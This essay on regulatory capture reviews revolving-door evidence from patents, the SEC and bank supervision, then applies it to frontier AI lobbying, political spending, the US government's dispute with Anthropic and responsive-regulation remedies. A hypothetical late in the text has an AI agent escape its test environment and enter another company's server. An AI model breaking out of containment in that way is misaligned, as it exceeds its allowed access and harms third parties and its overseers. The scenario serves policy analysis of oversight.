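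Even so, this study would not fully meet Carpenter and Moss's standard. Citations are a reasonable, contestable measure of the public interest, and the grants moved in the firms' favour. But the data cover only what examiners did, with no evidence that firms asked for it. Tabakovic and Wollmann say that nobody needed to make an explicit deal, since people may simply avoid annoying someone they are about to ask for a job.

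### Government lawyers who become defence lawyers

*Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014) found almost the reverse at the SEC. The researchers traced the careers of 336 trial lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about misleading company accounts between 1990 and 2007. About 31% of the lawyers left for private law firms. The researchers measured toughness by the damages collected, whether criminal proceedings accompanied the case, and whether the SEC charged the chief executive personally.

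In cases involving damages, SEC lawyers who later joined law firms had won more in damages than their colleagues, but they were no different on the other measures. The toughest were those who joined firms that specialised in defending clients against the SEC. Moving from the middle of the range of specialisation to the 75th percentile was associated with 28% higher damages, a 6.8% higher likelihood of criminal proceedings and a 7.4% higher likelihood of charges against the chief executive.

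This could mean that the prospect of a good job made lawyers work harder, or that defence firms recruit the best litigators, who would have been tough anyway. deHaan and colleagues controlled for education, experience and a lawyer's likelihood of leaving, and the results held. They argue that the distinction matters little for policy, because the lawyers who left had been tough in either case. But it does matter when deciding whether to ban lawyers from moving to defence firms. If job prospects create the effort, a ban would reduce it. If firms merely pick talented people, the main drawback of a ban would be that fewer of them apply to the agency.

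On some measures, future defence specialists also showed signs of leniency if they worked in Washington, near senior SEC officials, or later joined firms with many former SEC lawyers. Lawyers who had come to the SEC from private practice got much the same results as everyone else, though that sample was small.

The study's biggest gap is that it begins after the SEC has filed a case. An official could help a company by closing the investigation before then, and no court record would show it. Michael Smallberg, an investigator at a watchdog group, told The New York Times that his group had found contacts between current and former SEC staff long before litigation (*Study Casts Doubt Revolving Door Hurts SEC*). deHaan and colleagues tried to test for this indirectly. They reasoned that a lawyer could not easily decline to file a case with heavy press coverage, so any favour in such cases would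 have to appear in weaker charges. They found no such pattern, but they could not observe the abandoned investigations. In *Revolving Elites*, Cox and Thomas (2019) judged the research on SEC staff inconclusive.

### Bank supervisors

American banking is an unusually good place to test whether regulators apply the same rules in the same way. Since the mid-1990s, state and federal supervisors have taken turns examining many state-chartered banks, usually every 12 or 18 months. Both rate a bank's capital, management and other aspects of its condition from 1 (best) to 5. Because the schedule is fixed in advance, a bank in trouble cannot choose the more lenient examiner. In *Inconsistent Regulators*, Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2013) used this rotation to compare how state and federal supervisors rated the same banks from 1996 to 2010.

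Federal supervisors downgraded banks almost twice as often as state supervisors did, and state supervisors partly reversed this by upgrading more often. The gap was largest for management quality, where examiners have the most room for judgement. States whose supervisors were lenient relative to the federal ones had more bank failures, and their banks were less likely to repay government aid from the financial crisis. This suggests that the lenient supervisors were missing real problems or delaying action on them.

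The rotation is convincing evidence that state supervisors were softer, but it doesn't explain why. Agarwal and colleagues compared possible causes across states and found that local unemployment explained the most. They concluded that state supervisors went easy on banks partly out of concern for the local economy and partly because they lacked money and skilled staff. They found no support for corruption as a cause, and they counted the revolving door as corruption. In a 2012 version of the paper, they had listed capture by the industry as a partial explanation. Whether leniency counts as capture depends on the definition. A supervisor who spares a weak bank to protect local jobs helps the industry, but under Carpenter and Moss's test this is capture only if the banks worked to bring it about.

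*The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) uses about 34,000 CVs from a professional networking site to track the careers of current and former bank regulators. More regulators moved to the private sector when enforcement was severe, which is the opposite of what one would expect if banks rewarded leniency with jobs. More people also joined the regulatory agencies at such times, and that increase was larger.

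Lucca and colleagues think this fits a different explanation, which they call regulatory schooling. People join a regulator to learn complicated rules and then sell what they have learned. If so, officials might prefer needlessly complicated rules, which make their knowledge more valuable, and the public would suffer from that complexity rather than from lax enforcement. But the study did not measure the rules' complexity or connect any official's decisions to a later employer. Banks that face more enforcement also need more people who understand it, so they might hire more regulators regardless of how those regulators had behaved. Lucca and colleagues call their evidence somewhat naïve and say that it cannot rule out distortions at a finer level.

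The CVs also show that staff began leaving sooner. About 88% of those who started working in bank regulation in 1988 stayed for at least three years, compared with 64% of those who started in 2008. The best-educated left soonest. A regulator may lose expertise this way even if none of those who leave did favours for their future employers.

### When does a job offer reward leniency?

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the employers differ. A patent examiner's future employer was asking for a favourable decision, and the examiner's name appeared on the cover sheet of the office's letters to the firm. The examiner could therefore favour that particular firm, and the firm could notice. A law firm that hires an SEC lawyer wants someone who can win arguments for many clients, so it gains more from the lawyer's skill and reputation than from a past favour to one of those clients.

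The same person may be rigorous in general but lenient towards a future employer. Patents granted by departing examiners received about 6% to 9% more citations than those granted by their colleagues, except when the patents went to the examiners' future or prospective employers. An agency's average toughness is therefore a poor guide to whether its staff are doing favours. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) also finds that research conclusions about the revolving door can vary by agency.

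Frontier AI has features of both cases. Developers want to hire people who are good at finding flaws in models, which rewards rigour. But there are only a few developers, and each can easily learn who tested its models, so a tester who wants a job at one of them has a reason to go easy on that company.

An AI overseer could look for this bias by comparing each tester's findings on a future employer with the same tester's findings on other developers, but it would probably have far too few cases to learn much. Tabakovic and Wollmann needed a million applications to find about 170 that an examiner had decided for a future employer, whereas CAISI had completed just over 40 evaluations by May 2026. An overseer would therefore do better to make such favours difficult from the start than to count on detecting them afterwards. For instance, it could have a second tester with different career prospects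 check the results independently.

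## Do relations between governments and frontier AI developers show capture, hostility or both?

There are few regulatory decisions on frontier AI to study, so the evidence consists of interviews, counts of news stories, lobbying records and several well-documented disputes. This is good evidence that AI companies have a lot of influence over policy, but much weaker evidence that they have captured it. There is also plenty of hostility, mostly between particular companies and particular politicians, and the specialist overseers are often not involved.

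### How much influence do the companies have?

Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 for their paper *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024). They spoke with congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks and advocacy groups. Most interviewees were American, and none worked for a company developing general-purpose models. The researchers showed them a list of ways an industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

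| Mechanism | What it means | Interviews naming it (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Companies steer officials towards some problems and away from others | 15 |
| Advocacy | Companies lobby, hold private meetings and host events | 13 |
| Academic capture | Companies fund or promote researchers who then influence officials | 10 |
| Information management | Companies share information selectively or withhold it | 9 |
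| Status | Officials defer to people they look up to | 7 |
| Media capture | Companies influence journalists or news outlets | 7 |

These numbers show in how many interviews people treated a mechanism as important, not how often companies used it or whether it worked. Giving interviewees a list may also have prompted some of their answers.

Like Carpenter and Moss, Wei and colleagues count influence as capture only if it harms the public interest. Most of their interviewees did not think American policy on general-purpose AI was captured, although many worried about how much influence the industry had. They mainly feared that this influence would lead to weak regulation or none. The interviewees would have struggled to agree on a test of the public interest, since between them they named 14 goals for AI regulation.

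The study is nearly three years old. In early 2024 the United States, Britain and the EU were not yet enforcing any rules on general-purpose AI, so there was little enforcement to capture. But companies already had far more access to officials than anyone else. Wei and colleagues cite a count showing that industry organisations had hired 85% of the lobbyists working on AI in Washington in 2023. One interviewee said 77% of the meetings on AI that senior European Commission figures registered that year were with the industry. Officials who hear mostly from companies may well pick up the companies' view of what is practical, although officials would need to hear from companies under any sensible arrangement.

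Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) make the much stronger claim in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* that policymakers should treat the capture of AI regulation as an emergency. They drew up a list of 27 mechanisms of capture, searched 100 news articles for them, and found 249 instances across 89 of the articles. Twenty-five of the 100 articles came from a collection that researchers had already shared among themselves. The other 75 were Reuters stories published around three global AI summits and the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act.

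Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles that researchers had collected, but in only 3% of the Reuters stories. The revolving door appeared in 24% and 5%, respectively. The first set probably reflects what the researchers were worried about, and Reuters may miss lobbying that happens out of sight, so neither set reliably shows how common these practices are.

The labelling also required a lot of judgement. Two people labelled each article separately. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles, shared at least one for another 44, and shared none for the remaining 35. They then discussed their disagreements and dropped the labels they could not agree on. This is a reasonable way to handle difficult material, but another team might well have reached a different total.

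More seriously, many of the 27 mechanisms are not capture by Carpenter and Moss's standard. Apart from efforts to shape public debate, the most common mechanisms were disregarding existing laws and misinterpreting them. A company that breaks copyright law does not steer a regulator by doing so, though it may deserve a heavy fine. The list also includes hyping a technology and complaining that rules are unfair. Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs, so their counts cannot show that there is an emergency.

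Some of their individual cases are more informative. They found ten instances of the revolving door, and in four of these an official owned a stake in a company while in office. They also mention Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs who became an adviser to and shareholder in the French AI developer Mistral.

### Has policy moved against the public interest?

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a better test because it is a specific policy that went through several drafts. The code sets out how developers can meet their duties under the AI Act, and companies took part in drafting it. According to Birhane and colleagues, the code became weaker at each stage, until protections for human rights were optional. Companies had already lobbied hard over the Act. People interviewed by Wei and colleagues described attempts to widen an exemption for open-source models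 and to raise the computing threshold above which a model counts as advanced, which would have left fewer models under the stricter rules.

This case partly meets the standard of proof for capture. The AI Act's stated purposes include a high level of protection for fundamental rights, which provides a public standard, and optional protections fall short of it. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, obtained documents that it says show how years of industry pressure had sidelined human rights concerns.

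It is harder to show that this pressure caused the change. The Commission's president had herself called for deregulation, so the Commission might have accepted a weaker code anyway. The Act also aims to promote the use of AI, and an official could honestly believe that a lighter code served that aim better. The finished code also didn't satisfy the whole industry. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused.

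Capture could also take the form Stigler described, in which established firms use regulation to keep out newcomers. Thomas Metcalf warns of this in *AI safety and regulatory capture* (2025). In the abstract, reproduced on Longterm Wiki, he argues that powerful organisations could use safety rules to enrich themselves unjustly, and that few writers had examined the danger in detail. According to *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), he thinks AI is especially vulnerable because the technology changes quickly, companies know much more than regulators, and a few firms hold most of the resources. In September 2026 the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American competition law, voiced a similar suspicion of "moat digging", business slang for protecting a company from competitors.

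Metcalf describes a risk, but there is less evidence that developers have acted on it. Using AI policy to affect competition came up in only three of the 17 interviews in Wei and colleagues' study. An expert in one of those three thought that regulatory barriers hardly mattered when a training run could cost a billion dollars. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) opposes a central government regulator, partly for fear of capture, but notes that large technology firms have often exploited existing rules instead of seeking new barriers. The laws in California and New York would also do little to shield large developers from competition, because they put most of their duties on those developers and spare the start-ups that might challenge them.

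In the summer of 2026 the Trump administration was exploring ways to limit Chinese open models, according to an Axios report that NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* cites. Such limits would reduce competition for American developers that charge for their models. David Sacks, formerly the White House's adviser on AI, warned against using regulation to shield American companies in this way. But some people in the American industry also criticised limiting the models, which may pose real security risks. Showing capture would require evidence that American developers had sought the restrictions and that the security risks could not justify them.

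### SB 1047 and the split among developers

The first big American fight over frontier AI regulation concerned SB 1047, a bill that California state senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024. It applied to models that cost more than $100m to train. The bill would have required their developers to write safety plans, keep the ability to shut the models down and hire outside auditors. The state's attorney general could have sued companies that broke the rules.

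OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill. OpenAI argued that such rules should come from the federal government. Elon Musk, the owner of xAI, supported the bill. Anthropic asked for amendments, including the removal of a proposed state agency for frontier models. After the legislature made many of these changes, the company told the governor, Gavin Newsom, that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting that it singled out the largest models whether or not anyone used them in risky settings.

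The veto gave most of the industry what it wanted, but that alone does not show capture. Some academics and Democratic members of Congress had also opposed the bill, and someone with no ties to the industry could share Newsom's objection.

The loss of the proposed agency may have mattered more in the long run. A year later Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower law that Wiener also wrote, but California still has no testers of its own to check what developers report. Anthropic, though friendlier to regulation than most of its competitors, had asked the legislature to drop the agency. It may have had good reasons, since a small state agency might have done the job badly. Even so, a legislature that looks for industry influence only among a bill's open opponents could miss the request that changes the bill most.

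### The rival political funds

The same disagreement then moved into elections. Two networks of super PACs (American political groups that can spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates) took opposite sides in the 2026 campaign for Congress. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) describes their aims and backers. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, a syndicated Bloomberg story, reports their spending and results.

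| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light regulation, with one national rulebook that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards |
| Prominent backers | The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman | Anthropic and its co-founder Dario Amodei |
| Spending | At least $54m | More than $63m |
| Winning candidates | 41 of 48, with two races still uncalled | 10 of 17 |

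Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats, so its share of winners is weak evidence of its influence. Closer contests are better evidence. In a Democratic primary in New York, the network spent about $8m against Alex Bores, who co-wrote the state's RAISE Act, while Public First spent about $15m supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

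By Stan's count, super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8m on Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost, although Trump had carried the state by 18 points two years earlier. The network also spent more than $2m on advertising for Byron Donalds, who was elected governor of Florida and then supported state AI rules that the network's funders oppose. Public First helped elect Wiener to the House of Representatives.

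If AI money in politics was meant to capture Congress, it has achieved little for the amount spent. In October OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was clearly not working. But a network that wants to prevent new laws does not need many reliable allies, because a federal bill must pass both chambers and escape a presidential veto. Leading the Future's spokesman pointed out that AI regulation would need 60 votes in the Senate. NDTV Profit notes that access to legislators can help a determined opponent block a bill or extract concessions.

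Companies are also divided internally. Brockman backed out of a planned $25m donation to Leading the Future after many OpenAI employees objected to the campaign against Bores, according to NDTV Profit. He had given the same amount earlier in the year.

Politicians now have more to gain from attacking AI companies. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that anger over data centres helped Democrats win control of Congress. In NBC's exit poll, two-thirds of voters said that AI would do society more harm than good. *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler) reports that Senator Ed Markey joked about how many trees it would take to print the coming subpoenas.

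Some of this scrutiny may be overdue. But in Scholz's model, firms no longer gain leniency by complying if an agency's political allies reward it for being strict regardless of how firms behave. The new Congress could put a future AI regulator in that position. The regulator might then treat a developer that had spent money supporting safety rules no better than one that had fought them.

### When the government is the unpredictable party

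The sharpest clash of 2026 was between the federal government and Anthropic, a developer that wanted stronger regulation. In June the Commerce Department used export controls to block the company's Fable 5 and Mythos models for nearly three weeks. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the block, saying that the company had dealt with the government's safety concerns, according to NDTV. Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* cites a report by the news agency UPI that the restrictions followed a dispute involving the company's models and the Pentagon.

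Both accounts could be true, because officials can have a real security concern about a company they also dislike. But other developers cannot easily tell which lesson to draw. If safety was the reason, they can avoid a block by making their models safer. If the dispute was the reason, they have to stay on good terms with the administration, which is bad for any overseer that needs companies to speak frankly.

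OpenAI's GPT-5.6 offers a rough comparison. The administration delayed that model and approved it after negotiations, so Anthropic was not the only developer it intervened against. It treated Anthropic more harshly, though, taking models off the market rather than delaying a release. This could reflect politics, differences between the models, or when officials became worried. Miller and colleagues report that Brockman and his wife gave $50m during the election cycle, mostly to Republican campaigns, but do not report any link between these donations and the approval of GPT-5.6.

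The quarrel with Anthropic also seems to have affected CAISI, the government's testing centre. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, left as director less than a week after taking office. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that the White House had him removed after realising where he used to work. Chris Fall replaced him in April and resigned after three months, for reasons the administration did not disclose. Arvind Raman, the head of CAISI's parent agency, became acting director.

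There is a reasonable case for removing Burns. CAISI tests the models of only a few companies, so a director who recently worked for one of them has a conflict of interest. But CAISI's head of AI safety in mid-2026 had led a research team at OpenAI. His post was less senior, which may explain why he was treated differently. If it does not, the White House was objecting to Anthropic in particular rather than to industry ties. A company's political standing would then affect who could run the body that tests it and its competitors.

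CAISI had three heads within months, which gave developers little chance to build a working relationship with any of them. The White House also left CAISI out of Gold Eagle, a new programme for coordinating reports of cyber vulnerabilities, although the Commerce Department took part.

CAISI's role had changed before these departures, when its 2025 mandate shifted towards standards and innovation (Mehta, 2026, *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*). A weak testing centre might suit some developers, but the administration had taken office promising light regulation and may have made the change without their influence. The shift does not count as capture without evidence that companies brought it about.

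### Could politicians or other industries misuse a regulator?

The clash with Anthropic lends some support to one argument against creating a powerful AI regulator, which is that groups other than AI companies might also want to use it for their own purposes. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* points out that AI threatens the economic interests of many established groups, including universities, healthcare providers, lawyers, financial firms and media companies. If a regulator could refuse to approve a model until it was satisfied that the model gave safe legal advice, lawyers who feared for their fees would have a reason to keep finding faults. Some of the faults would be real, so the motive would be hard to detect. An administration could use the same power to punish a developer that had refused it a favour.

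The danger is real, but it is a weaker argument against having a regulator than it seems. The United States left its specialist body without powers, yet the Commerce Department could still use export controls against Anthropic. The officials who intervened did not have to say in advance what a developer must do to satisfy them.

A new regulator could still make matters worse. Politicians who want to stop a model now have to adapt export controls, but a regulator that could withhold approval indefinitely without giving reasons would give them a tool designed for the purpose. The risk of misuse depends largely on how much discretion officials have and whether a court or legislature can make them justify their decisions. California's SB 53 gives officials little discretion to misuse, but that also means it would do little to help an honest regulator stop a dangerous model.

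## Can a regulator cooperate with firms without being captured?

Scholz advised regulators to build cooperation through repeated dealings with the same firms, but these dealings also give firms time to win the regulator over. The lawyer and economist Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite described this dilemma in *Tripartism* (1991) and developed their answer in *Responsive Regulation* (1992).

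Braithwaite and Peter Grabosky had earlier studied 96 Australian business regulators. Agencies were more likely to cooperate with firms, and less likely to prosecute them, if they oversaw few companies and only one industry, if their inspectors kept visiting the same companies, and if many inspectors had come from the industry. Ayres and Braithwaite point out that this pattern fits two theories equally well. In Scholz's model, frequent dealings make cooperation worthwhile. In the other, they make corruption easier, because each side can gradually learn whether to trust the other with a corrupt bargain, and a firm can keep buying the same favour for years. Ayres and Braithwaite say this is why police corruption is more common in vice squads, which deal with the same offenders repeatedly, than among detectives who investigate burglaries.

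A specialist regulator of frontier AI would meet all four conditions, so it would have unusually good prospects of both cooperation and capture.

Giving the regulator power to punish does not remove the risk. The study of the 96 regulators also found that corruption was more likely in agencies that combined close relationships with regular sanctions, though Ayres and Braithwaite call the data highly speculative. They summarise the finding as "Cooperation corrupts; cooperation qualified by the possibility of defection corrupts absolutely!" An official who could punish a firm but usually chooses not to can offer that leniency in return for a bribe. This is awkward for their own proposal, which relies on the same combination.

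### What the usual remedies cost

Limiting officials' discretion takes away a regulator's ability to reward cooperation. Ayres and Braithwaite say that officials who must stick to the rulebook are also less able to look for the most efficient solution to a problem such as pollution. Punitive enforcement makes the rulebook longer, because firms respond by looking for loopholes and the state writes more specific rules to close them. Detailed rules work especially badly where technology changes quickly. If a law listed the tests that every AI developer must run, an inspector could not accept a better test invented the following year.

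Another remedy is to have one agency oversee many industries, so that no single industry dominates its attention. An agency responsible for AI, telecoms and medical devices would be harder for AI developers to win over. But it would also meet each developer less often and employ fewer people who understood the models, so it might rely more on the developers' explanations.

Agencies can also rotate their staff, but this breaks up working relationships as well as friendships. Suppose a developer's *w*, the discounted chance of a further encounter, is 0.9, well above the threshold of 2/3 in the constructed game. If half of all encounters bring a new official who knows nothing of the developer's record, the effective figure falls to 0.45 and the developer does better by evading. Good files can repair some of the damage, but they help less with informal understandings, like those of the California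 pollution agency that would discuss a firm's progress only by phone.

Governments can restrict the revolving door between regulators and industry instead. De Chiara and Schwarz (2023), in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, explain why ordinary anti-corruption measures may not be enough. A bribe needs an explicit agreement, which a whistleblower can expose, but an official who wants an industry job can learn what firms like just by watching whom they hired before. De Chiara and Schwarz think closing the revolving door can solve capture but warn that it can create other inefficiencies.

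### The enforcement pyramid

Ayres and Braithwaite wanted to keep regulators' discretion and long relationships with firms, and to control the abuse of both in other ways. The first part of their answer is responsive regulation, in which a regulator starts with persuasion and moves to heavier sanctions only if a firm does not cooperate. They picture the sanctions as a pyramid because the regulator should use the gentle ones at the base often and the severe ones at the top rarely. *Responsive Regulation and Developing Economies* (Braithwaite, 2005) matches each part of the pyramid to an assumption about the firm.

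| Part of the pyramid | Assumption about the firm | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Base | It is willing to comply | Talks, advice and an agreed plan to put things right |
| Middle | It complies only if that pays | Warnings, then increasingly heavy penalties |
| Top | It is incompetent or irrational | Removal of managers, or suspension or loss of its licence |

The regulator begins at the base because it seldom knows which kind of firm it is facing. Braithwaite, who had spent long periods watching inspectors at work in nursing homes, found that some managers cared mostly about money, some cared mostly about residents, and many switched between the two. Treating a conscientious nurse as a cheat insults her and may lose her goodwill, while a manager interested only in profit will exploit an inspector's trust, but only until the next visit. If the firm puts things right after the regulator escalates,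 the regulator moves back down.

The top of the pyramid matters even if the regulator hardly ever uses it. A firm that refuses a reasonable plan at the base knows that each further refusal will bring a harsher sanction, so it will usually do better to accept the plan, including any compensation or new safety systems it has to pay for. Braithwaite argues that this makes punishment cheap for the state, because firms largely punish themselves. The regulator can then save its lawyers for the few firms that keep refusing.

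Governments have built pyramids of this kind. Colin Scott's *The regulatory state and beyond* describes Ireland's Consumer Protection Act of 2007, which lets the regulator escalate from advice and warnings to compliance notices, written undertakings, prohibition orders, fixed payments and finally prosecution.

### Tripartism and its three powers

A pyramid tells an honest regulator what to do next, but a captured one can simply stay at the base and call it persuasion. Ayres and Braithwaite therefore propose tripartism, which makes a public interest group a full third party beside the regulator and the firm. The group would get three powers:

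- access to all the information that the regulator has;
- a seat at the table when the regulator and the firm negotiate;
- the same right as the regulator to sue or prosecute under the law.

The powers depend on one another. The group needs the information to tell whether a deal is good, and it needs the right to sue so that the others at the table cannot ignore it. If it has only the right to sue, it can do little except attack deals after others have made them. Ayres and Braithwaite think this is roughly what happened in the United States, where groups worried about capture went to court to narrow officials' discretion.

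The seat matters because people tend to accommodate whoever is in front of them. Ayres and Braithwaite cite a study of the 1971 American wage and price freeze, in which applicants who came in person were twice as likely to get an accommodating response as those who wrote. This was equally true of unions, small businesses and giant corporations.

Third parties also make capture more expensive. Suppose a developer can get the regulator to overlook an evasion worth $8m by spending $3m on lobbying and favours. If two other groups can bring cases independently, the developer has to win them over too. At $3m each, winning over the regulator and both groups costs $9m, which is more than the evasion is worth, and some activists would refuse any amount.

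But a firm can capture a public interest group too, and any body added to watch the group could also be captured. Ayres and Braithwaite propose making the group replaceable. They borrow the idea from economics, where a company with no current competitors may still keep its prices low if a newcomer could easily enter the market. Rival groups should be able to compete for the seat, and members of the group should be able to vote out a representative who has become too lenient with the firm. Most members will rarely pay attention, but it is enough if a few read the minutes and can alert the others.

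The group can be self-interested. Ayres and Braithwaite suggest that car rental firms might be good guardians of car quality, and flour millers of competition in wheat. By the same logic, cyber insurers might make good guardians against AI models that help hackers.

The nearest working example is workplace safety. When Ayres and Braithwaite wrote, most Australian states had recently given elected union safety representatives powers of this sort, and Victoria had 14,000 workplace safety representatives and 200 government inspectors. Still, Ayres and Braithwaite call their case for tripartism purely theoretical and say it needs testing in each industry before anyone adopts it.

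### Why some capture might be desirable

Ayres and Braithwaite use "capture" more broadly than Carpenter and Moss do. In their model, a regulator is captured to the extent that it counts the firm's interests as its own. It gives weight *a* to the firm's score and 1 − *a* to its original score, where *a* ranges from 0, when it ignores the firm's score, to 1, when it considers nothing else.

In the constructed game, a regulator that enforces to the letter against a complying firm scores 5 and the firm scores 0. If the regulator gives the firm's score a weight of *a*, it values this outcome at only 5 × (1 − *a*). Mutual cooperation is still worth 3, because both sides score 3. The regulator therefore prefers cooperating with a complying firm to harassing it when *a* is above 0.4. Ayres and Braithwaite call giving weight to the firm's interests efficient capture if it moves the two sides from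 mutual hostility to cooperation, since both end up better off.

The same sympathy can also make the regulator tolerate cheating. If the firm evades and the regulator is flexible, the regulator scores 0 and the firm scores 5. A partly captured regulator values that outcome at 5*a* and fighting back at 1, so it stops fighting back once *a* exceeds 0.2. With these scores, a regulator that becomes steadily more sympathetic will start letting firms cheat before it stops being tempted to harass honest ones.

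With other scores, the order reverses. If exploiting the other side earns 4 instead of 5, and mutual hostility earns 2 instead of 1, the regulator is no longer tempted to harass the firm once *a* exceeds 0.25, but it still punishes evasion until *a* reaches 0.5. Between those values, some sympathy for the firm prevents harassment without weakening enforcement.

Nobody could measure *a* in a real agency, so the practical lesson is about training and professional norms. Ayres and Braithwaite want officials to disapprove of a colleague who is unreasonable with a cooperative firm as much as one who lets a cheating firm go unpunished. These norms would separate useful sympathy from the harmful kind. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, useful sympathy would not be capture, because it does not harm the public.

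### A late incident report

Suppose an AI agent that a frontier developer is testing breaks out of its test environment and gets into another company's server, and that the law requires a report within three days. The developer stops the agent at once but does not report the incident until day 24. The regulator can agree a plan with the developer, issue a compliance notice, fine the developer $1m a day, or suspend its use of the model.

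An official starts at the base by asking what happened. The developer says its engineers spent three weeks reading logs before they were sure. It promises to report suspected incidents within three days and, within a month, to put a named manager in charge of reporting them. The official agrees not to seek a penalty.

If only the official and the developer are involved, the next step depends entirely on her. A month later, the developer has appointed nobody. She could issue a compliance notice, but the developer is about to give her team early access to its next model, and she does not want to spoil the relationship. She allows another month, then another, and each extension seems reasonable. Nobody else knows that there was a deadline. When the developer reports a second incident 40 days late, she finds it hard to justify a fine, because the developer's lawyers can point to months of tolerance.

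Now suppose an association of hospitals has the third seat, because an escaped agent could damage its members' systems. Its staff read the incident file and attend the first meeting. They ask whether anyone has told the company that owns the server, and the plan now includes telling it. When the month runs out, they ask the official to issue the compliance notice. She can truthfully tell the developer that the association will go to court if she does nothing, so she can be strict without seeming to turn on the developer. The developer appoints a manager within a week, and the official goes back to informal talks.

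If the developer had still done nothing, it would have faced fines of $1m a day, probably far more than it could save by delaying an appointment. If the fines had also failed, its managers most likely could not run a reporting system, and the regulator would have suspended use of the model until someone else was running that system.

All this assumes that the developer had contained the agent. Braithwaite's presumption in favour of talking first covers even safety breaches at nuclear power plants, but he allows exceptions for compelling reasons. An agent still at large would surely be such a reason, and the regulator should order a shutdown before it discusses reporting procedures.

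### Is capture a stable trait?

The official in the example has no ties to the industry and is not looking for a job there. She gives way because of the position she is in. *In and Out of the Revolving Door* (Makkai and Braithwaite 1992) tested whether capture generally works like this, using data on Australian nursing home inspectors.

Makkai and Braithwaite found three distinct attitudes that could indicate capture among nursing home inspectors: identifying with the industry, sympathising with nursing homes' problems in meeting the standards, and lacking toughness. Inspectors who showed one attitude did not necessarily show the others, which suggests that capture is not a fixed trait. Inspectors who had been senior managers in the industry tended to be less tough in their attitudes. Past jobs did not predict the other two attitudes, but hoping for a future job in the industry did.

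None of this did much to explain how tough inspectors were in practice. Makkai and Braithwaite conclude that capture is a situational problem and that remedies need to change the situation. They consider it a flawed policy to ban regulators from hiring people from the industry, or to ban staff from leaving for jobs in it.

Their result supports having a third party present when regulators deal with firms, though one of the researchers had helped to invent tripartism. It is weaker evidence against restrictions on the revolving door. Tabakovic and Wollmann's patent examiners were lenient mainly towards firms that might hire them, and a measure of an inspector's general toughness could miss this. Nursing homes are also numerous, whereas a tester of frontier models may have only a few possible employers in the industry.

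Makkai and Braithwaite also found that tougher inspectors were more likely to leave the agency. A regulator could therefore grow softer over the years even if no individual inspector did. Including a third party in negotiations with firms would not help the regulator keep its tougher inspectors.

### Who would the third party serve?

*Self-interest and responsive regulation* argues that Ayres and Braithwaite underestimate the many subtle influences of interest groups, so their reforms are unlikely to make regulation serve the general welfare. Ayres and Braithwaite already accept that most of the groups will be private interests, but they rely on competition for the seat and on judges, who would decide any case a group brought.

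Competition for the seat may be weak in AI, because few groups have the technical staff to do the job and some depend on the industry's money. Anthropic, for example, was a prominent backer of Public First. If a group funded by Anthropic held the seat, it would read confidential incident reports from Anthropic's competitors. Public money would help, and *Tripartism* mentions a proposal to give every citizen vouchers to assign to groups of their choice, with the state favouring the groups that received the most.

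Critics also fear that a third party would prolong conflict. Trade union leaders can win votes by fighting hard, even when they lose, and a campaign group may lose donations if it becomes conciliatory. Scholz himself later compared workplace safety enforcement in 34 American states and found it less effective where workers were more involved. But he measured involvement by the number of complaints, and poor enforcement could itself cause complaints.

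Ayres and Braithwaite reply that groups are aggressive largely because others exclude them. A group that cannot see what a firm has done cannot play tit-for-tat. Suppose the group is scored as the regulator is in the constructed game, and thinks a firm is 90% likely to be complying. It would then average 2.7 points by being flexible and 4.6 by being strict, and strictness would score higher at any other probability too. Once the group can see the firm's conduct, it can gain more over time by rewarding compliance.

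This argument is persuasive for a group that wants the law to work, but less so for one that thinks nobody should build frontier AI at all, because better information about a developer's compliance would not make that group more conciliatory. The group would still have to convince a judge, perhaps against evidence from both the regulator and the developer. But even a hopeless lawsuit over the late report would lead the developer to involve a lawyer in writing its next one.

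The more common problem may be that the third party is too weak to challenge the firm. In studies of workplace safety committees that Ayres and Braithwaite cite, managers sometimes told workers what the rules required, and the workers deferred to them. A small charity could easily defer to a developer's engineers in the same way. Ayres and Braithwaite say that tripartism will not work where the weaker party has no power base and no information, and they want the state to pay for that party's technical advisers.

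### Credible threats and secret models

A severe sanction deters only if firms believe the regulator would use it. If a developer sees a 1% chance of losing $1bn, its expected loss is $10m, which is less than the $15m expected loss from a $30m fine it thinks is 50% likely. Scott calls an enforcement pyramid "broken" if there is a large gap between warnings and the next sanction. Most breaches are too small to justify closing a company, so a regulator whose only power is closure is arguably worse off than one with no formal powers.

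In the United States, CAISI can advise frontier AI firms and the Commerce Department can take a model off the market, as it did with Anthropic's, but there is little between the two. The AI Act gives the European Commission more of these intermediate powers, though the Commission has barely begun to use them.

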